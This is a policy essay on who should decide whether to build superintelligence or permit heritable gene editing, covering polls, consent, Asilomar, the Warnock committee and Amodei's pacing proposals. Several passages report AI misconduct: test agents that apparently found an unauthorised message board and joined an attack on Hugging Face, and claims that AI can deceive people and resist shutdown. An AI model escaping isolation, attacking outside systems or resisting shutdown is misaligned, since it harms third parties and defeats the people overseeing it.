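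Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark appears to have subtracted that figure from 100. His 95% therefore includes roughly 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and another 20% with no clear position. The poll supports the claim that 64% oppose development under present conditions.

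The questions in the Declaration poll were more leading. In the main one, voters chose between a vision of AI that combined human control with child protection, privacy and legal liability, and one that offered speed and few rules. They preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but a voter who cared only about children would have made the same choice as one who feared extinction. Respondents also rated how far they agreed with the Declaration's own principle on superintelligence. 69% agreed, but that figure is probably somewhat high because people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys.

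The independent pollsters found the same unease but less support for a halt. In the 2025 poll, which asked about each policy separately, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Quinnipiac made people choose between a pause and a slowdown, and only 30% chose the pause. The difference in format alone could explain much of the gap, though the polls were also a year apart and their questions differed in other ways. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. None of these questions were specifically about superintelligence, and people may well be stricter about it than about AI in general. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports an October 2026 Bryson Gillette study in which over half of US voters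 opposed companies building superintelligence.

There is no strong public buy-in for superintelligence in the United States today, and it is unclear whether people would give or refuse it after learning more. In the 2025 poll, 79% of people who scored high on knowledge of AI considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown, so it partly measured awareness of danger. The gap may therefore not mean that information makes people more cautious. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were also more open than average to unrestricted development.

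### "No one voted for this"

Many critics of AI companies object to how the decision to build the technology was made, regardless of poll results. In November 2026 the newsletter Obsolete complained that "no one voted for" the attempt to build machines that replace human labour. It argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build them, while the companies consult people only on how the machines should behave. Steven Boykey Sidley makes a similar complaint in Daily Maverick, where he quotes the campaigner Tristan Harris as saying that six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Sidley wants a vote but admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. Ekō's petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), compares the world to a laboratory and the public to test subjects.

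Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the accusation. He wrote that he wants AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", and he has suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments, which he thinks would take years to arrange. He also said that he would not yet give legislatures a role in writing the principles that guide his company's AI, because they are too slow. Obsolete points out that he expects extremely powerful AI as early as 2027. If he is right about both the timing and the legislatures, the public will have its say after the technology is built.

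### The argument, step by step

The complaint and the two sets of conditions suggest an argument of this form:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave and irreversible risk without their consent.
2. Anyone who builds a superintelligence or makes heritable changes to human genes exposes other people to such a risk.
3. Elections have not given that consent.
4. Public deliberation can give it.
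5. Developers must therefore wait until public deliberation has ended in agreement.

Ekō's comparison with a laboratory shows both the appeal of requiring consent and its difficulty. A volunteer in a drug trial can refuse to take part, but nobody could opt out of a world that contains a superintelligence. Consent in the medical sense would therefore require all eight billion people to agree, a standard that no motorway or power station has ever met. Defenders must mean that a public can accept a risk collectively, through a procedure in which everyone counts. People on the losing side have still not consented, but they have had a fair say. So the argument rests more on legitimacy, the first of the reasons that Dryzek and colleagues give, than on consent.

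The argument about risk is stronger for AI than for gene editing. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and signed the Statement, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams. This is one scientist's judgement, and no data could confirm it, but a far smaller chance would be grave enough to support the argument. An error in gene editing first harms one child, and parents already make risky medical decisions for their children. The public's claim to a say grows with the number of edited children and their descendants.

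Elections have also given the public some say. Elected governments in many countries have prohibited heritable editing. On AI, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has openly rejected a moratorium, and voters can punish his party for it. But a voter picks one candidate for a whole bundle of policies, so a vote for Johnson's party is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about superintelligence. And the complaint holds in full for people in Kenya or Brazil, who would bear the risk of an American superintelligence without any vote on who governs America.

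The weakest step in the argument is the one from deliberation to consent. A hundred citizens, however well informed, have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else, and Dryzek and colleagues do not claim otherwise. An assembly can work out what a well-informed public might think, but permission would still have to come from a legislature, a referendum or a treaty. *Obsolete* mentions both an assembly and a "Brexit-scale referendum" as ways to decide whether AI may improve itself, and the argument needs something like the first followed by the second.

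### How much agreement, and whose?

"Broad consensus" and "strong buy-in" have no agreed number. The choice of number could settle the outcome, as the 2025 poll shows. Suppose that scientists did prove superhuman AI safe and that everyone kept to their answers:

| Who accepts development | Running total |
|---|---|
| People who accept it already | 16% |
| People who were waiting for proof of safety | about 50% |
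| People with an ambiguous position | about 66% |
| Everyone else except those who said "never" | about 70% |

A higher threshold lets a smaller minority block the technology. A simple majority vote would be too close to call, and a two-thirds majority would require support from nearly everyone without a firm view. A three-quarters majority would be impossible because the 30% who said "never" could block it alone.

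Supporters can reply that constitutions deliberately set high thresholds for changes that are hard to undo. An amendment to the US constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and few people call this minority rule. The same reasoning would set a lower bar for embryo selection, which a society can stop, than for superintelligence. Consensus can also mean that most people agree and the rest had a real chance to change their minds. But whoever applies the rule would need to set the threshold in advance. Otherwise each side will claim or deny consensus to suit the result it wants, and developers could declare the condition met.

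All four polls covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. If every country had to agree, a single government could keep a cure from all the others. If a majority of the world's population were enough, China and India together would have more than a third of the votes, and Americans might have to accept a technology that most of them reject.

One country can also defeat the rule by not waiting. Johnson's stated reason for opposing a moratorium is that China would overtake the United States. The activist Andrea Miotti accepts this premise in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* and concludes that a national ban must come with an international policy to prevent and deter development everywhere. At a rally in September 2026, covered in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders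 pointed to the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can agree. The agreement shows that hostile governments will limit a weapon they both fear. But those governments owned the missiles and could count them, whereas companies and scattered researchers develop AI. The two leaders also reached their agreement without a public vote, so it is better evidence that a halt is possible than that the world's public could ever lift one.

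### Why should waiting need no consent?

Waiting for public agreement can also harm people without their consent. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, some people who die during a prohibition might otherwise have lived. A rule that requires consent to build the technology but not to delay it seems to favour the status quo.

One common reply is that exposing someone to a danger is worse than failing to rescue them. A dying patient has a strong claim to treatment, but not to treatment that might kill everyone else. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because governments that prohibit the technology are also acting, by stopping willing researchers from helping willing patients.

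Campaigners also argue that society would lose less by waiting than it seems. Signatories such as the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore want rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases, and oppose only autonomous machines that nobody can control. If ordinary AI can deliver most of the cures, a prohibition on superintelligence delays only the rest. The loss from delaying heritable editing is even smaller, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested.

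The size of the stakes matters more than either reply. About 60 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.7% of everyone living. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate could easily believe that a year of safety work would achieve this. A risk of one in a thousand is too small to fall by that much, so someone who accepts that figure would see the prohibition as a disaster. Like Bostrom's models, this calculation leaves out future generations.

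This calculation justifies a delay only while the delay makes the technology safer. Once scientists agree that the technology is safe, the calculation no longer supports banning it until the public approves. Anyone defending the ban must then argue that people are entitled to refuse a safe technology they do not want, even if others die without it. Some will accept that argument for superintelligence, which would change everyone's life, but reject it for repairing a fatal mutation in one family's embryo.

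Governments could make the rule more even-handed by giving any prohibition an end date, so that it lapses after perhaps five years unless the public renews it. Supporters of the prohibition would then need public agreement too. But if the public remained divided, the prohibition would lapse, so developers would only have to wait for it to end.

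## The view that experts and institutions should lead

Many scientists, officials and AI executives want specialists and standing institutions to make decisions about gene editing and advanced AI. They would decide within the law and consult the public as they went, without first needing the broad agreement that campaigners demand. Aviation regulation works in roughly this way. Elected politicians create an aviation authority, and its engineers write the rules, such as how often a mechanic must inspect an engine. Airlines and passengers can comment on the rules, but passengers do not vote on them.

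### Why specialists?

Some of the judgements are very hard. Before licensing the first pregnancy with an edited embryo, a regulator would have to decide whether the laboratory's search for unintended cuts in the DNA could have missed any. A regulator assessing an AI model would have to decide whether it behaved well in a test only because it had recognised the test. Lay people can learn a lot in a week, but the right checks change as researchers discover new problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei draws this lesson from the voluntary safety rules of his company, Anthropic. He writes that if the company fixes a list of requirements in advance, unimportant ones will probably take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company or an agency can revise its list fairly quickly, but a legislature takes longer, and a government that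 has put the list to a referendum may feel unable to change it.

Delay is a problem in itself because Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, Amodei argues, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Existing officials can move faster. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about cyberattacks forced US officials to improvise regulation twice in one summer, first for models from Anthropic and then for models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

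Institutions can also keep secrets. A detailed report on whether a model helps people make biological weapons might help them do so. An agency can show such a report to a few vetted staff, but an assembly that hears its evidence in public could not use it.

The last reason is that officials can be held accountable. If the head of an agency makes a bad decision, a court can overturn it, a minister can dismiss her, and voters can dismiss the minister. A citizens' assembly disbands after it reports, so nobody can remove its members if their advice turns out badly.

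This view doesn't exclude the public. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. It cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. But the two jobs overlap. An engineer who decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is acceptable has made a value judgement, even if it looks like a technical one.

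### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from animal viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. A few lawyers spoke, and journalists attended.

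The participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level of risk to a level of containment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. High-risk work needed sealed rooms, and scientists were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also judged a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, too risky for anyone to attempt yet. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme and made its grants conditional on them. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared infections failed to appear.

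Asilomar therefore settled how to do the experiments safely. The organisers left human modification and biological weapons off the agenda. This made agreement possible, because 140 people who shared a profession could compare containment methods in four days but were unlikely to agree on the ethics of redesigning people. Human modification was not taken up until 1980, when the leaders of national Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations complained to President Carter that nobody was properly overseeing it. A presidential commission reported on the subject in 1982, and an NIH committee then began to review proposals for human gene therapy.

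In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a panel of residents to examine them. After several months the panel recommended that the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. This is only one case, but it suggests that outsiders could find the scientists' safety rules convincing even when free to reject them, and that lay people could master the subject in less time than the NIH had taken to write its guidelines.

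### The Warnock Committee, 1982 to 1984

The first baby conceived by IVF was born in Britain in 1978, and the technique left doctors with spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, while others saw it as a cluster of cells. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to address the moral question directly. It included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and social workers, and only a few members did scientific research.

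The Warnock committee asked how people should treat embryos, given that they disagreed about what an embryo is. It didn't try to settle when a human life begins, because no evidence could have resolved that. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the start of the body's axis, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Anne McLaren, the committee's embryologist, explained this biology to her colleagues. But the biology alone didn't determine the limit, since the committee could also have picked the first nerve cells or the first heartbeat. Warnock, who liked to say that everyone can count to fourteen, wanted a number of days because an inspector can check it.

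The members never reached consensus. Three opposed all research on embryos and another four opposed creating embryos for research, and the report printed their dissents. But they produced a rule that many people could accept, even if it matched nobody's principles exactly. The report also recommended a licensing authority, with substantial lay membership, to inspect clinics and laboratories.

Parliament was not bound by any of this, and in February 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have banned embryo research. The bill's opponents then used up the time available for it. Meanwhile, medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority. After five more years of argument, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to permit research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created a statutory authority.

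That authority has since dealt with techniques that Warnock's committee could not have examined. In 2016 it licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos, provided that nobody implanted them or grew them beyond 14 days. British law now limits embryo testing to a few purposes, chiefly avoiding serious disease, so clinics there cannot legally offer to select embryos for intelligence.

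Warnock's process is the best precedent for this position, but twelve years passed between the first IVF birth and the Act. That delay was tolerable because the feared wrong happened to one embryo at a time. If AI developers are even roughly right about their own progress, a twelve-year process would end long after the technology it was meant to govern had arrived.

### Amodei's plan to slow AI down

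In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) reports that the agents found an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors.

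He does not want to stop. He wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and he thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three parts:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
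2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators come first because no company will slow down for long on a rival's word. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if companies agree on a pace among themselves, a court could treat the deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which US antitrust law forbids. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the second part of the plan probably needs government involvement, and perhaps an act of Congress.

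Amodei says that regulating all the leading US companies would be the most effective way to set a pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time. In June he proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation authority, with the power to block any model that failed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, went further and outlined a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the law would let the government stop a company from training a model as well as from selling it.

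He wants several democracies to share oversight because he does not trust any one government with it. In a television interview that Obsolete quotes, he said a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". The worry is reasonable, since a government with the only superintelligence might never have to face another election. But no such body exists, and voters would find it harder to influence than their own parliament.

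On public deliberation, the September essay says only that society must have a say in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for the discussion. It does not propose that the public decide whether to build the technology.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Amodei took his title from an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As Fortune (2026) explains, they were asking for the means to slow down if it ever became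 necessary, so a signature doesn't show that someone wanted a slowdown in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone.

The government gave them much less than Amodei wanted. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

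- monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

The accord is a page long and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

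A voluntary scheme can be a useful first step. Britain's voluntary licensing authority inspected embryo research for several years before Parliament replaced it, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify" the four layers in law. But the British doctors knew that a government committee had already recommended a statutory regulator and that many MPs wanted to ban their work, whereas the AI companies signed beside a president who had just refused to slow them down.

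### Who sets the question, and who can overrule the answer

Critics of expert leadership object that specialists have usually framed the question before anyone else is involved, typically by asking how to develop a technology rather than whether to. Specialists also have a stake in the answer. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and they concluded that most of them could go ahead. Such interests can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because people who have spent their careers on a technique tend to see its promise clearly and to find objections to it vague.

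Defenders reply that elected bodies appoint the experts and can overrule them. This fits Warnock's committee well. Ministers chose its members and gave it a remit that covered ethics as well as safety, so it was free to recommend a ban. MPs could then have decided differently, and nearly did. The reply fits Asilomar less well, because the scientists convened themselves. Still, most of them depended on public grants, which gave the NIH leverage over them, and the residents of Cambridge could have refused the research.

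The reply also creates a problem for people who mainly want caution, because elected leaders can overrule experts in either direction. In September 2026, Trump overruled the experts who wanted to slow down.

AI developers fit the reply in some respects. They operate under laws that Congress can change at any time, and several of their leaders are asking for a regulator with power to stop them, which companies rarely do. Permanent evaluators who may publish bad news are a real burden on Anthropic, so *Il Foglio* considers that commitment credible, but it points out that the rest of the plan would bind Anthropic's competitors too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush smaller rivals. If so, Amodei's proposals could be both sincere and profitable, and outsiders cannot reliably tell how much each motive counts.

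In other respects the developers do not fit this view. No elected body appointed them. Townhall reports that when a CBS interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he answered "no one" and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with so few people making these decisions. Investment and sales fund their companies, so no public funder can restrain them as the NIH restrained biologists. Overruling them would take a new law, which Amodei says may come too late.

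Outside evaluators can close only part of this gap. The essay compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. If the companies do, the evaluators depend on them, and if evaluators earn a fifth of what the company staff beside them earn, many will apply for jobs at the company. Company funding could still work, since US banks pay fees that fund their own federal examiners. Those examiners are protected because the government hires them and the bank cannot send them away. A law could give AI evaluators the same protection.

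Such a law would still leave AI companies to make the largest decision, whether to try to build superintelligence at all. A regulator on the aviation model could block dangerous systems one by one, but it could not decide whether anyone should be trying to build superintelligence unless legislators gave it that power. Amodei writes that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a judgment the company would make itself.

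## The view that individuals and developers should be free to decide

Many liberals and libertarians would rather let parents and companies decide for themselves than have a referendum or an expert regulator make one decision for everybody.

### Reproductive liberty

John Robertson, an American law professor, made the best-known legal case for leaving such choices to parents. Procreative liberty, as Robertson (2008) defines it in the *George Washington Law Review*, is freedom from state interference in deciding whether to have children. The state must leave a couple alone, but it need not pay for their IVF. Dov Fox, another law professor, sets out how Robertson extended this freedom to genes, in an essay excerpted on the blog barnoldlaw (2018):

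1. People are generally free to choose whether to reproduce.
2. The genes they expect a child to have will affect that choice.
3. People should therefore be generally free to use genetic information when they choose.

A couple who both carry a mutation for cystic fibrosis may decide not to have children unless they can test their embryos. For them, a ban on testing comes close to a ban on reproducing. This argument against a ban is weaker for a couple who will have a child anyway and would like a taller one, because the ban denies them only the extra height. Robertson instead defended enhancement as part of parents' discretion in raising their children.

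He drew on court decisions including *Roe v. Wade*, which the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022. That weakened the constitutional argument, but the moral argument never depended on the court's rulings.

### The genetic supermarket

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a market version of this view in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He observed that biologists worried about which types of people to design and who would control the process. He suggested instead a "genetic supermarket" in which parents would order what they wanted "within certain moral limits" and nobody would decide humanity's future centrally. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) treats the passage as one of the earliest descriptions of liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose their children's genes freely and the state should not prescribe or promote any choice. The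 philosopher Nicholas Agar made the name familiar in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004).

Parents differ from one another, which is one reason to let them decide rather than a committee. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, feared that a committee's limited outlook would limit human variety. Judging by what scientists had written on the subject, he expected them to give great weight to intelligence and perhaps too little to other qualities. He also warned that parents' free choices could reduce variety if fashion led them to converge on a few types.

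Recent advocates accept more limits than Nozick spelled out. Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, would let parents decide unless they cause the child pain or shorten the child's life, act on a belief that some group is inferior, or make their choice because they are unwilling to love and care for the child. For enhancements that alter only body cells, Gurcan also requires that society be able to correct any unjustified effects on other people.

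*Great minds think different*, a 2019 paper on gene editing and personality, recommends deferring to parents when in doubt, because they usually have better incentives than regulators to work out what will help their children flourish. Regulators have their own narrow views about which traits matter. Complicated rules also favour the rich, who can travel to a clinic abroad. The paper therefore proposes a few simple laws against serious harm, with room for local communities to try different arrangements.

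### Why a vote can look like state eugenics

The eugenic programmes of the twentieth century sterilised people whom officials judged unfit. Defenders of the genetic supermarket think the wrong lay in the state's power to decide what kinds of people there should be. Friedman points out in *Eugenics and Libertarianism* that Herbert Spencer, often blamed for compulsory eugenics, believed in laissez-faire and so never proposed that government should improve human heredity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts liberal eugenics, which relies on individual choice and plural values, with coercive state programmes.

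A vote would not remove this worry, since elected legislatures passed many of the sterilisation laws. If 60% of voters ban selection for intelligence, they restrict the reasons the other 40% may act on when choosing among their own embryos. Someone must also enforce the distinction between avoiding a defect and improving a child. Singer, in *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*, expects a government panel to do this, and notes that some people may find that more dangerous than the market.

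The science writer Ronald Bailey makes the argument in its most general form in his 2011 manifesto *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis. He says that technologies dealing with birth and death need protection from "even democratic meddling". Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about ultimate questions however long they discuss them. He concludes that a majority has no more right to impose its view of enhancement than to impose its religion. People who object can abstain, as the Amish do with much modern technology, without making their neighbours abstain.

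The comparison with state eugenics fits some laws much better than others. A law that made every couple select for intelligence would repeat the wrong of state eugenics, and Bailey fears that voters might want one if enhancement made the economy far more productive. A ban on selecting for intelligence also restricts liberty and needs a good reason, but it leaves everyone able to have children, unlike the sterilisation that eugenic laws imposed.

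### Can a designed child be an equal?

Under the argument so far, parents decide about enhancement, but the child has to live with the result. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had recently clashed with Peter Sloterdijk over the subject, objected on the child's behalf in *The Future of Human Nature* (English edition 2003).

Habermas holds that relations between free and equal people are reversible in principle. A parent who edits an embryo to produce a musician makes a lasting decision about a child, who can never do the same to the parent. If the child grows up to hate music, she can reject her parents' intention but cannot undo the edit. Habermas thinks she could then no longer see herself as "the undivided author" of her own life. He considers upbringing different because a child can argue with her parents and later discard what they taught her. He does accept intervention against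 severe disease, where parents can safely presume that the child would agree.

The usual reply is that upbringing also shapes children without their consent, often permanently. Nobody chooses a first language, and a person who spent her childhood practicing the piano cannot get those years back. Glover says that homes and schools would be impoverished if they tried only to prevent defects and never encouraged curiosity or generosity. Bailey adds that a child would surely consent to 20 more IQ points or a stronger immune system. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, quoted in The New Atlantis, argues that the origin of a person's genome has no more bearing on her moral status than noble birth does.

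Buchanan's point is a good reply to the claim that a designed person would really be inferior. It is less effective against Habermas's worry about how she would see herself, which is partly a prediction about psychology. Bailey cites research finding that IVF children and their parents were as well adjusted as other families, despite bioethicists' fears in the 1970s. This is mildly reassuring, but those parents had not chosen their children's talents.

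The comparison with upbringing works better, but it implies that parents' choices about enhancement should have limits, as their choices about upbringing do. Glover imagines a sect whose members want their children to be born with a religious symbol on their faces and unable to read. A state that makes parents send their children to school could forbid that choice for the same reason. Choosing general abilities such as a good memory is easier to defend than choosing a talent to fulfil a parent's plan, because general abilities leave a child more options.

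Habermas's objection has little force against embryo selection as companies now sell it. Parents who select an embryo do not alter anyone, and their child would not have existed if they had chosen another embryo. Where the objection succeeds, it supports a law that protects children from being designed. It does not give voters a right to choose children's traits, because voters would be imposing their intentions on the child just as parents would.

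### If every family selects for height

Tall people earn more on average, even among people with the same education, and are more likely to have a long-term partner. Parents who want the best for a child therefore have a reason to choose a taller one. But the advantage comes from being taller than other people, so, as Singer points out, a height of 6 feet 3 inches is no advantage where the average is 6 feet 6.

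Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family gains 3 points if its child is taller than their peers, loses 3 if the child is shorter, and loses 1 by selecting for height, because of the expense of fees, food and bigger buildings.

| | Other families do not select | Other families select |
|---|---|---|
| One family selects | +2 | −1 |
| One family does not select | 0 | −3 |

Selecting leaves the family 2 points better off whatever the others do. But if every family selects, each ends up with −1 when all could have had 0, which economists call a collective action problem.

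Gyngell and Douglas think the race would have limits. When researchers control for health and income, height is associated with greater well-being only in men, and extreme height strains the heart. Selecting for other traits might do more harm. One variant of the DARC gene protects against malaria but makes people more susceptible to HIV. If every parent in a country chose the other variant to protect against HIV, each child might be slightly safer, but a malaria epidemic could make a large part of the population ill at once.

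A libertarian might answer that parents have a right to choose and that the harm is speculative. Gyngell and Douglas reply that parental rights already have limits, such as compulsory schooling. They also consider the philosopher John Harris's rule that the state should restrict reproductive technologies only to prevent harms that are "real and present". The state could stop parents from giving a child a poison that killed in 1% of cases, so a low probability doesn't excuse a grave harm. A harm can also justify restrictions when each family contributes only a little to it, just as governments forbid people to burn household waste even though one bonfire hardly affects the air.

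Markets sometimes correct themselves. Nozick hoped that if parents chose too many boys, others would see that girls were in demand and choose girls. *Great minds think different* reports no major imbalance from sex selection in Western countries, although sex-selective abortion left China and India with a large surplus of boys. Choices about height would not correct themselves even in this way, because a shortage of short people does not make shortness an advantage.

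The height case therefore shows that the right to choose should not be unlimited, but much of the liberty argument still holds. Parents who select for a longer life take nothing from anyone else's child. Intelligence is a mixed case, because a higher test score may win one child a university place at another's expense, but clever colleagues also make each other more productive. The state could tax or cap selection for height and leave most other choices alone. Advocates of the market can still fairly insist that anyone who proposes a rule compare the market's failures with the likely failures of government.

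A view based on choice also has to address price, because families who cannot afford enhancement cannot choose it. *Modular Ontologies for Genetically Modified People and their Bioethical Implications* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who expects mass production to make enhancement cheaper, as it did cars and clothing. Singer is less confident and would rather have the state subsidise enhancement for everyone. If that cost too much, he would support a free lottery for the package that rich families buy, funded by a tax on enhancement.

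### Should voters decide about AI?

Townhall, a conservative news site, applied the market argument to AI in late 2026, after the CBS interview in which Dario Amodei agreed that nobody had elected him. The article argues that nobody should have, because fear tends to outweigh everything else and a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It says customers show what they want by what they buy, even when that contradicts what they tell pollsters. It adds that competition punishes companies that take bad risks, and that no single magnate has a monopoly on the future. It concludes that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent.

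Bailey's earlier manifesto, written before the present AI industry existed, uses the laser to support the claim that nobody can foresee how a technology will be used. In 1960 people reputedly described the laser as an invention looking for a job. By 2011 lasers were cutting metal, reshaping corneas and carrying internet traffic. Voters in a 1960 referendum could not have considered uses that nobody had thought of.

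The laser is a good reason not to demand proof of benefit before research begins. The article offers little evidence that voters would react with fear, and the panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that approved recombinant DNA research in the 1970s is a counterexample. But its members had spent months on the question, so voters who had not might still react as the article predicts.

Purchases are also poor evidence of whether people want superintelligence. Someone who pays for a chatbot shows only that she finds it worth the price. Part of her money may go towards building superintelligence, but she cannot buy the chatbot without funding that research, and people who buy nothing have no influence. Competition lets her switch to a rival if the chatbot is bad, but it protects her less against a dangerous race to build superintelligence, because each company fears falling behind if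 it slows down alone.

### If one developer's system escapes control

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage was small, but the company had not agreed to take part in the test. A more capable system that escaped could harm people who had never used any AI. Neither careful competitors nor the freedom not to buy AI products would protect them.

John Stuart Mill's principle, which Singer uses to defend reproductive choice, allows the state to interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. An escaped AI system would harm others, so the principle allows the state to restrict its developer. Harris's requirement that harm be "real and present" doesn't exempt the developer either, for the same reason it didn't exempt parents who use a poison that kills 1 child in 100.

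Defenders of the market can propose letting victims sue, so that developers have a reason to be careful. This works for damage that a company can pay for. But suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage, roughly a year of world output. The expected loss to other people is $1 trillion. Because the company cannot lose more than it owns, its expected loss is only $10 billion, a hundredth as much. The threat of lawsuits also wouldn't deter a company from risking a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to sue.

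A developer is not entitled to decide alone how much danger to impose on strangers. The case for letting developers build and sell AI freely still holds when failures mainly harm willing customers or when the developer can compensate the victims, as is true of most present products. The libertarian distrust of concentrated power also remains sound, and it applies as much to a government that controls a superintelligence as to a company that does.

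A regulator with power to stop dangerous projects could prevent such harm without a referendum, and might do it better. But Townhall leaves it to democracy to decide who holds power and how far that power reaches. If a superintelligence would give its owner power over everyone else, then by the article's own reasoning the decision to build one should be made democratically.

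## The view that open debate can do harm

Someone can believe that the public is entitled to decide about superintelligence or embryo selection and still expect an open debate to make things worse. Warnings about a powerful technology may attract people who want to build it. Discussing which children parents should select may demean disabled people even before anyone reaches a conclusion. Legislators and newspapers may also give time to future machines that they would otherwise have given to people harmed by existing ones. Different people hold these worries, and a good reply to one often does not answer another.

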